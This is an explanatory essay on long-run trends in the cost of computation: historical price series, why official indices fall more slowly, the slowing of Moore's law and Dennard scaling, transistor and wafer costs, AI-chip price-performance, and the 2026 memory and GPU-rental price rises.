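Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, improved faster. Engineers designed them for video and games, but since about 2010 AI researchers have increasingly used them for machine learning. Coyle and Hampton find that the chips' cost per FLOP/s halved every 2.1 years until 2015 and every 3.7 years after that. This decline in cost slowed far less than it did for ordinary processors.

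How much this offsets the slowdown depends on the share of the world's computing that runs on graphics chips. Nobody has good data on that share, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If it was 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the combined cost fell in 2015–22 at a rate that would halve it every 16 years. If the share grew by 30% a year, to about half of all computing, the fall was fast enough to halve the cost every 3.6 years.

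The 3.6-year halving time is slightly shorter than that for either kind of chip alone, so it needs careful interpretation. The difference is much bigger with the later break years. From 2017 to 2022, processors and graphics chips each halved in cost about every 4.8 years, but the combined index halved every 2.4. An average can fall faster than both of its parts only if users are moving from the more expensive part to the cheaper one. Switching saves money for anyone whose program can run on the cheaper chips, but it is a one-off gain that ends once everyone who can switch has done so.

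### What the method leaves out

Nordhaus thinks his series, if anything, understates progress, because computers now do things that no earlier machine could do at any price. A benchmark from the 1960s, for example, could not have included simulations of particle physics. This is a reasonable argument about what computers are worth, but it can't be quantified, because a task that was once impossible has no earlier cost to compare.

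A stronger objection from the other side is that Nordhaus's measure covers calculation and leaves out most of the rest of the machine. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that storage and input and output handling made up most of the cost of some systems. It cites the economist Robert Gordon, whose index for mainframes includes these other features. In Gordon's index, the price of a mainframe of constant quality fell 922-fold from 1951 to 1983, while Nordhaus's rates give a 90,000-fold fall in the cost of computation over the same years. Even if Gordon didn't adjust his prices for inflation, that would explain only a factor of about four of the difference.

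The choice of benchmark matters less than this, but it still affects the estimated rate of progress. Nordhaus compared two sets of office tests on the same 30 personal computers from 1998–99. Performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.38 a year on one and 0.24 on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, the slower of these tests gave a rate of 0.52, compared with 0.62 for his own index. Over ten years, those rates produce a 180-fold and a 490-fold improvement, respectively.

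Coyle and Hampton also had to chain benchmarks, and they based some of the links on a single machine. For example, one Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 edition of a SPEC test and 9.86 on the 2017 edition, so they multiplied every 2017 score by 83/9.86. This assumes that the ratio is the same for all machines. SPEC warns that no formula can convert scores between two of its earlier editions for all systems.

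The two studies also differ in that Nordhaus used the prices of whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton used those of processors alone. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The case, drives and assembly probably get cheaper more slowly than chips do, so a series based on chips alone should fall faster than one based on whole computers. Yet Coyle and Hampton's series falls more slowly than Nordhaus's, so the difference in prices can't have caused the slowdown and may have hidden some of it.

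### Why official price indices fall more slowly

Government statisticians have recorded a much smaller improvement. Nordhaus reports that the official US price index for computers, relative to prices in general, fell from 1969 to 2004 by 18.7% a year in a table and 23% in the text. These may be the same figure in two forms, since a dollar buys 23% more each year when a price falls by 18.7%. At 18.7% a year, the official index fell roughly a thousand-fold in 35 years. At Nordhaus's own rate for almost the same period, the cost of computation fell about 50 million-fold.

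Much of the gap arises because the two measure different things. The official method, called hedonic pricing, estimates how much buyers pay for features such as memory and disk space, and uses these estimates to track the price of a computer of constant quality. Nordhaus accepts that a computer that calculates a million times faster is not worth a million times as much to its owner. He argues that as computation became cheaper, the value of an extra computation probably fell by a similar amount, so the growth in computing power did not bring equally large gains in welfare.

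The official figures for processors have a separate problem. Statisticians traditionally followed the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it released better ones. Adams and Sawyer explain that after about 2010, Intel usually kept a chip at its original price until it was discontinued. In 2017 it replaced one $182 processor with a faster model at the same price. An index that follows only existing chips misses that improvement.

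Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) tried to correct the official index of processor prices in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* Their own index fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, against 8% for the official one. If they are right, there was no slowdown in those years, because prices were halving in less than two years. But their figure is hard to reconcile with the PassMark scores. A 43% annual fall means a dollar bought at least eight times as much performance after five years, whereas Intel's $200–299 chips improved 3.2-fold in almost eleven. The official index probably understated the fall in prices, but their correction seems too large.

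Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that the cost of processor computing fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold from 2000 to 2022, depending on the benchmark. The official index for semiconductors fell only threefold.

### One exponential or several

Nordhaus's chart of costs since 1945 looks close to a straight line because of its scale. On a line joining the 1945 and 2006 ends of his fitted trend, costs halve every 1.5 years. In 1985, the fitted cost was about 70 times the cost on that line. That gap takes up only about a seventh of the chart's height because costs fell by more than twelve orders of magnitude over the whole period.

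The record is better described as several exponentials joined together than as one. Cost barely changed before 1944. It then halved every 1.5 to 3 years until 1985, about once a year until the early 2000s, and more slowly after that. Computing improved by an enormous factor in every decade from 1945 to 2006, but its doubling time varied too much between decades to fit a single exponential.

Forecasts of computing costs depend heavily on which period's trend is extended. Someone who extended the 1975–85 trend to 2006 would have predicted a 90-fold fall in cost, but the actual fall was 1.3 million-fold. Someone who extended Nordhaus's last rate from 2005 to 2022 would have predicted a 31,000-fold fall, which was far too large. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, processors became about 10 times cheaper on average and 28 times cheaper on the best benchmark. Graphics chips became about 70 times cheaper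 from 2006.

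## The transistor: Moore's law and its partial end

Processors got cheaper more slowly after the early 2000s, partly because of changes in transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up chips. People use "Moore's law" for several trends in transistors, and these trends ended at different times. Clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. The cost of a transistor stopped falling sometime between 2012 and 2025, depending on whose figures are right. The number of transistors per package is still growing fast, but mostly because manufacturers put more silicon into each package.

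### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should hold to make each one as cheap as possible. A piece of silicon costs about the same to process however many components it holds, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond a certain point the ruined chips cost more than the extra components save. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

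The number of components per chip that made each component cheapest had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

Moore remarked that smaller components could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, but he did not forecast how fast computers would become. The popular claim that chip performance doubles every 18 months appears in neither his 1965 paper nor his 1975 one. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found nobody who could trace the 18-month figure to its source. Speed can rise without a change in the number of transistors. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and an improved version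 with the same number of transistors ran 41 million in 1991.

By 1975, the most complex chips had indeed doubled in complexity about every year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, attributed the growth since 1959 to three causes.

| Cause | Growth, 1959–75 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
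| All three together | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Cleverer design mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on the gaps between components. Moore thought designers had nearly used up this source of growth and could get at most another factor of four from it. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. He therefore predicted the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980.

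The pace slowed to about that rate, but earlier than Moore expected. Mollick explains that Moore was counting on a new type of memory chip to supply the last gains from clever design. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick adds that Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore had found none near the limit of what was possible. The chart therefore shows the most complex chips that manufacturers could sensibly make, and typical chips often had fewer components.

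### Dennard scaling

Computers got faster as transistors shrank because of Dennard scaling, a rule separate from Moore's law. Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked it out for the type of transistor that later became standard. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), they considered what happens when engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor k.

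Such a transistor has a gate, separated from the silicon below by a thin insulating layer. When the voltage on the gate is high enough, current flows through the silicon. To switch the next transistor, this current has to charge that transistor's gate, so the switching time depends on how much charge the gate needs and how fast the current supplies it. In the table, k = 1.4 halves the transistor's area.

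| Quantity | How it follows | Change | If k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | chosen by the designer | ÷ k | 0.7 |
| Voltage (V) | chosen by the designer | ÷ k | 0.7 |
| Area | length × width | ÷ k² | 0.5 |
| Capacitance (C), the charge stored per volt | proportional to area ÷ insulator thickness | ÷ k | 0.7 |
| Current (I) | V ÷ resistance, which stays the same | ÷ k | 0.7 |
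| Switching time | C × V ÷ I | ÷ k | 0.7 |
| Frequency (f) | 1 ÷ switching time | × k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | V × I | ÷ k² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | none | 1 |

The IBM team tested the rule by building transistors with insulators of two thicknesses, one a fifth of the other. The two kinds matched closely in electrical behaviour once the team adjusted voltage and current by the same factor. In the ideal case, a fivefold shrink fits 25 times as many transistors into the same area, and each switches five times as fast. The chip can perform 125 times as many switches per second without getting hotter.

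Shrinking a chip's components improves its wires less than its transistors. A thinner wire has higher resistance, and Dennard and colleagues calculated that this cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance. Delays in long wires therefore limit how much a chip gains from faster transistors.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. The argument is convincing for the years when clock speeds were also rising. But transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, so it is less strictly necessary when clock speed is fixed.

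### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard scaling ended because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls tenfold for each fixed step down in voltage, and the size of this step depends on temperature but not on the size of the transistor. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this behaviour "does not scale as desired".

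Suppose the current through a transistor falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts that its gate voltage drops below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, as in the IBM team's scaled-down design, a transistor that is switched off still leaks a ten-thousandth of the current that flows at the threshold. Halving all the voltages lowers the threshold to 0.2 volts and raises the leak to a hundredth, which is a hundred times larger as a share. Every idle transistor on the chip wastes power this way. Cooling the chip would make the current fall more steeply, but ordinary computers have to work at room temperature.

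By about 2004, lowering the voltage further would have caused too much leakage, so it settled at around one volt. A transistor's power use is its voltage, V, times its current, I. The current is the charge moved at each switch, C × V, where C is the capacitance, times the number of switches per second, f, so the power is C × V² × f. If V stays fixed while C falls by a factor of k and f rises by the same factor, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit into the same area. At k = 1.4, the heat per unit of area about doubles with each generation.

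Holding the clock speed constant still allows a 1.4-fold increase in heat, so designers also have to leave parts of a chip switched off or running slowly much of the time. Muehlhauser and Rieber say this problem, known as "dark silicon", could threaten further growth in computing per dollar.

### What more cores could replace

Since faster clocks were no longer an option, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. Two cores do twice the work of one only if the work can be divided between them. If a share p of a program can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

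1 / [(1 − p) + p/n].

This formula is Amdahl's law. With p = 90%, the program runs 3.1 times as fast on four cores and 6.4 times as fast on sixteen, but it can't run more than ten times as fast on any number of cores. This fits Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks, on which costs fell faster for running many tasks at once than for running a single task.

Specialised chips, such as graphics chips, use more of their transistors for arithmetic and fewer for controlling which instruction runs next. This suits AI, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. It helps little when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, and nothing has fully replaced rising clock speeds for that kind of work.

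### The cost of a transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines his law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip with twice as many transistors costs about the same, each transistor costs about half as much.

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, discs of silicon that are now usually 300 mm across. The cost of a transistor is therefore

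price of a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it.

A new generation of chip technology makes transistors cheaper only if the number of working transistors per wafer rises by a larger percentage than the price of the wafer. The industry names each generation after a length, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, but these names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.

Good evidence suggests that the fall in the cost of a transistor slowed sharply, or stopped, at the 28 nm generation, which entered mass production in 2012. Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that it had stopped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. He had an interest in this conclusion because he ran a company that was developing an alternative to shrinking transistors. Milind Shah of Google, which had no such interest, later reached the same result. Each generation had previously cut the cost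 by about 30%, but Shah's figures show it flat or rising since 28 nm. If his figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real cost still fell, but only by two or three per cent a year.

Patel and Ahmad, two chip analysts, date the change later. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (2022), they estimate that the move from 5 nm to 3 nm at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, raised wafer prices by about 35%. The densest version of the new process fitted 56% more transistors into the same area, which cut the cost per transistor by about 15%. A typical chip fitted only 30% more, so its cost per transistor stayed about the same. They call the 15% cut the weakest for any major generation in more than 50 years. If so, every generation between 28 nm and 5 nm must have cut the cost by more, which contradicts Shah. The wafer prices that could settle the disagreement are confidential.

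Press estimates for the next generation are about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2 nm one, a ratio of 1.5. The 2 nm process fits at least 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area, according to TSMC's *Logic*, a summary of the company's research. If the same share of each wafer works, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of

1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30,

which is a rise of 30%. To keep the cost flat, the 2 nm wafer would have to sell for $23,000.

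The result depends heavily on the wafer prices used. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* prices a 3 nm wafer at $18,500, which makes the rise steeper. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) prices the same wafer at $25,000–27,000, which almost removes the rise. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* gives a lower price for the 2 nm wafer instead.

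| Source of the prices | 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round press figures | $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% |
| Tom's Hardware | $18,500 | $30,000 | +41% |
| TechNode | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | −3% to +4% |
| PhoneArena | $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | −4% to +4% |

In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025) disputes the round figures. His firm, TechInsights, used TSMC's accounts to estimate that large customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. He also expected 2 nm wafers to sell for less than $30,000, because few customers would accept the steep rise in cost per transistor that price would bring. But even in the most favourable row of the table, cost per transistor falls by only 4%, compared with about 30% per generation before 28 nm.

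Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst, thinks the cost per transistor is now clearly rising. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), he estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nm and will cost roughly $11 at A16, the generation after 2 nm. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures. One reason for the rise is that factories have become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at 2 nm and A16.

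Prices could still move either way. TSMC plans to raise its prices, including those for older generations, by 10% in 2027, as Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*. But the Japanese company Rapidus plans to sell 2 nm-class wafers for about $20,000 that year, according to Shilov (2026) in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. If Rapidus matches TSMC's density and wastes no more of each wafer, its transistors would be 13% cheaper than those on a $20,000 3 nm wafer.

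### Density since 2020

Transistors are still getting smaller, but slowly. The table shows TSMC's gains for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits. The 2 nm process entered mass production in late 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). The figure for A14, which is due in 2028, comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

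| Step | Start of production | Transistors in the same area |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm (the widely used version) | 2020 to 2023 | × 1.3 |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 2023 to late 2025 | × 1.15 or slightly more |
| 2 nm to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 | × 1.2 |

Together these steps multiply density by about 1.8 in eight years, so it doubles only every nine or ten years. A13, due in 2029, will save another 6% of area, according to TSMC (2026). Memory has lowered the average gain. Patel and Ahmad report that memory cells in the widely used version of 3 nm are exactly the same size as at 5 nm.

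Figures for transistors per square millimetre are less useful for following the trend because they depend on the method used. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives 313 million for TSMC's 2 nm process, while TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives 236 million. Finished chips can also fall short of published figures. Analysts had put TSMC's 5 nm process at 171 million, but Apple's first 5 nm chip averaged 134 million, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*.

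Manufacturers can still increase the total number of transistors quickly by joining several chips in one package. SemiWiki reports a projection that the computing transistors in one of TSMC's packages will increase up to 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, doubling about every 11 months. This makes much more powerful machines possible, but most of the increase comes from using more silicon, which buyers must pay for. It therefore improves price-performance much less than shrinking transistors used to.

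### A target that helped to fulfil itself

Moore's law may have lasted so long partly because companies planned around it. Mollick argues that competition from Japan made the pace hard to escape. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government funded 40% of a joint research programme for five electronics companies. American manufacturers then tried to prepare for the generation after next while developing the 64K memory chip, and ran late. Their Japanese rivals improved an existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Companies lost customers if they fell behind the expected schedule or delayed a product to leap ahead.

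American chipmakers published their first shared technology roadmap in 1992, according to Hutcheson (2026) in *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*. Suppliers and chipmakers could then prepare for the same generation at the same time, which may partly explain why the doubling was steady.

But planning can't explain the whole trend. Complexity had already doubled every year until 1975, and Moore told Mollick that even then, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Setting a target also wasn't enough to overcome physical limits. The industry's 2002 roadmap forecast clock speeds up to 2016, and Kurzweil used it for a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, but Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual speeds fell far short of the forecast.

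## AI chips and memory prices, 2023 to 2026

Transistors have almost stopped getting cheaper, but the performance of AI chips per dollar kept rising until at least the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, a pace that doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. By 2026, however, memory prices and the cost of renting an AI chip were rising steeply.

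### What a dollar spent on AI chips buys

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold).

The estimate weights each chip by its share of the quarter's spending, so it reflects what people bought, which was mostly Nvidia chips, rather than the best value available.

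Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. AI chips can use numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and usually run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Without this adjustment, a manufacturer could appear to double its chips' speed by switching to shorter numbers. But the adjustment may go too far, because if an AI model works equally well with 8-bit numbers, the switch makes it cheaper to run, and Epoch AI's measure leaves out that gain.

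The table shows totals of Epoch AI's chip-by-chip figures for five of the twelve quarters. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Blackwell is the generation that replaced it.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Q1 2024 | 22.4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Q3 2024 | 32.4 | 0 | 1.03 |
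| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An exponential trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year. Using only the first and last quarters gives 40%, because the series was nearly flat at both ends.

Epoch AI puts the 90% interval for the growth rate at 36% to 66% a year, which over ten years would mean a 22-fold to 159-fold improvement. Even this interval may be too narrow, since the data contain only one complete change of chip generation and can't show how regularly such changes come. A longer comparison gives some support to the central figure of 49%. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip of 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year, though this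 again compares only two machines.

The performance figures in the formula are peaks from manufacturers' specification sheets, not the speeds of real programs. Most prices are confidential, so Epoch AI estimated them from reported deals and executives' statements. It uses one price per chip for all quarters, except for the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so for those chips it uses the cost of having them made. Nvidia's price also includes a large profit margin, which partly explains why the GB300 scores 2.3 on the scale in the table while Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9.

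### Slower trends over longer periods

Older data show slower progress. An earlier Epoch AI analysis measured how fast 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 processed 32-bit numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, fitted exponential trends to the longest new dataset, which covers 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025.

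| Data | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–25 | Bit-operations per second | 49% | 1.7 years |
| The same, without removing inflation | Bit-operations per second | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 chips, 2006–21 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 26 of these used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP/s | 40% | 2.1 years |
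| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–25 | 16-bit FLOP/s | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–25 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–25 | Memory on the chip's board | 9% | 8.0 years |

These figures don't show that progress sped up after 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust launch prices for inflation, so the best comparison for their 41% for 16-bit arithmetic is Epoch AI's 45%. The four-percentage-point gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate.

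The 16-bit trend also contains a large one-off gain. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the MIT team used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. Nvidia then added 16-bit hardware and, from 2017, tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together these made its top chips roughly ten times faster at 16-bit work. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years equals about 14% a year. Nvidia has since moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that using ever shorter numbers can keep producing gains.

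Progress was much slower for anything that didn't suit AI. Many scientists need 64-bit arithmetic, but on chips with few 64-bit units, its performance per dollar took 14 years to double. Memory capacity per dollar took eight years to double, and the speed of data transfer between memory and chip improved no faster. Chips have to wait when data arrive late, so memory was already limiting AI hardware before memory became scarce.

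### Memory prices in 2026

According to TechSpot, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts in August 2026 showing that memory prices were back at their 2007 level. TechSpot also cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024.

Stanford's *Memory Prices* is one of the longest public records of what memory costs. It continues John McCallum's price list, which begins in 1957, and since mid-2024 it has used the price of the cheapest new memory module on Amazon each month. That price can be well below what a typical buyer pays. The record is in ordinary dollars but is also available in constant 2024 dollars, and the choice affects any claim that progress has been undone. If general inflation averaged 2.5% a year, a gigabyte with the same price in ordinary dollars in 2026 as in 2007 would still be about 37% cheaper in constant dollars.

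Memory prices have kept rising since August. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32 GB kit of DDR5, the current type of memory for personal computers, averaged about $675, or $21 per gigabyte, in the United States in late November. A one-gigabyte chip of the older DDR4 type cost $27.50 in October, after its price had risen for 19 months in a row, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). Manufacturing costs can hardly explain why an old chip costs more per gigabyte than a finished kit of newer memory.

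AI is the main cause. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Rojas cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. By that estimate, each additional gigabyte of HBM removes about three gigabytes from the supply for phones and computers.

The rise in memory prices is slowing, at least in contracts between manufacturers and large buyers. The research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then by less and less in each half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts add up to a further 8–31% rise over 2027, and Pritchard reports that the firm expects prices to fall in 2028. Flash memory, which phones use for storage,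 should get cheaper sooner. TrendForce expects an oversupply in 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

Others expect a longer shortage. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the leading manufacturers would supply 30–50% less DRAM for the next two or three quarters. The head of memory maker SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply even after 2030, though his company benefits if customers believe this and order early.

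### The price of renting a chip

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also sells price data and helps clients find chips to rent, so it has a financial interest in the market.

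Demand for AI chips grew quickly, partly because AI agents that work through many steps use much more computing than a chatbot does. The growth surprised most people in the market, who had expected chip rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Higher memory prices also made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or cancelled their orders in response.

The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle of the price range falls from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then climbs to $2.40 by April 2026, reversing about half of the earlier fall.

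Prices since then are harder to follow because the available indexes measure different things. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22% in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. None of these figures can simply be added to SemiAnalysis's series, which covers one-year contracts.

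The shortage of rental chips may already be easing. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents were still higher than at the start of the year.

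### Does a shortage end the trend?

A product's price can rise while the cost of making it falls. In a shortage, the price depends on what the most eager buyers will pay, and the seller keeps the difference between price and cost as profit. High profits attract investment in new factories, and prices fall once those factories are running. A shortage therefore only interrupts a long decline in price, unless the cost of production has also stopped falling.

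Memory still seems to be getting cheaper to make. According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), Samsung's latest process yields about 70% more memory per wafer than an earlier one. Even if each wafer cost 20% more to process, the cost per gigabyte would fall by 29%.

Earlier shortages ended in steep price falls. Windows computers needed about four times as much memory as their predecessors, which caused a shortage in 1993 and 1994. Manufacturers announced some 50 new factories in 1995–96, and prices fell by more than 60%. The booms of 2010 and 2017–18 ended similarly. Patel and colleagues note that memory booms have usually ended within one or two years, but they expect this one to last longer. Deloitte, which Rojas cites, expects little new factory capacity before 2029 or 2030.

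The shortage will probably end, but memory is unlikely to return to its old rate of progress, because progress had slowed long before the shortage began. Patel and colleagues estimate that the density of DRAM only about doubled over the past decade, or 7% a year, compared with a 100-fold increase per decade, or 58% a year, at its fastest. Growth slowed because a DRAM cell stores each bit as an electric charge, which is now so small that sensors cannot easily distinguish it from noise.

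The evidence on AI chips is incomplete. The rent on an H100 does not show how much newer chips cost to make, and those chips might still offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's series could show whether they do, but it ends in December 2025, before most of the price rises could affect it. A fall in its figures for 2026 would not necessarily mean that the technology had stopped improving, because a higher profit margin at Nvidia would also lower performance per dollar.

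### Spending and training compute

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than the performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth at 5 times a year for the leading language models since 2020, and the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Since training compute equals spending multiplied by computing per dollar, the contribution of cheaper computing is

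5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.4 times a year.

Measured in logarithmic rates, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute (1.25 of 1.61). The split is rough because both inputs are rounded estimates. If costs had tripled each year, spending would account for 68% of the growth, and if they had quadrupled, 86%. The remaining growth, a factor of 1.4 a year, is close to the 41–49% a year found for chips, which makes the split more credible. Most of the growth in training compute therefore reflects larger budgets rather than better technology.

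Chip sales show a similar pattern over the whole period, but spending's share of the growth has fallen. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so spending accounted for 75% of the growth in computing power sold. In the first year, it accounted for nearly all of the growth. From early 2024 to the end of 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold, while the move to Blackwell chips raised performance per dollar 2.5-fold.

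Budgets can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would spend $150 billion on one in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2032. The table shows how training compute would grow if spending slowed while computing per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
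|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| 2-fold | 2.9-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 3.0 years |
| None | 1.4-fold | 23 months | 6.5 years |

Epoch AI thinks the current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". That is possible only if the largest training runs take a fast-growing share of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 5-fold for training compute. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the total would double every year and be 16 times as large by 2030. The share would have to start below about 6% to stay under 100%, and the trend would still have to slow soon after 2030.

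Higher memory prices reduce what larger budgets can buy. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by 9% in 2027. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory sales in 2027, so the effect may be smaller.

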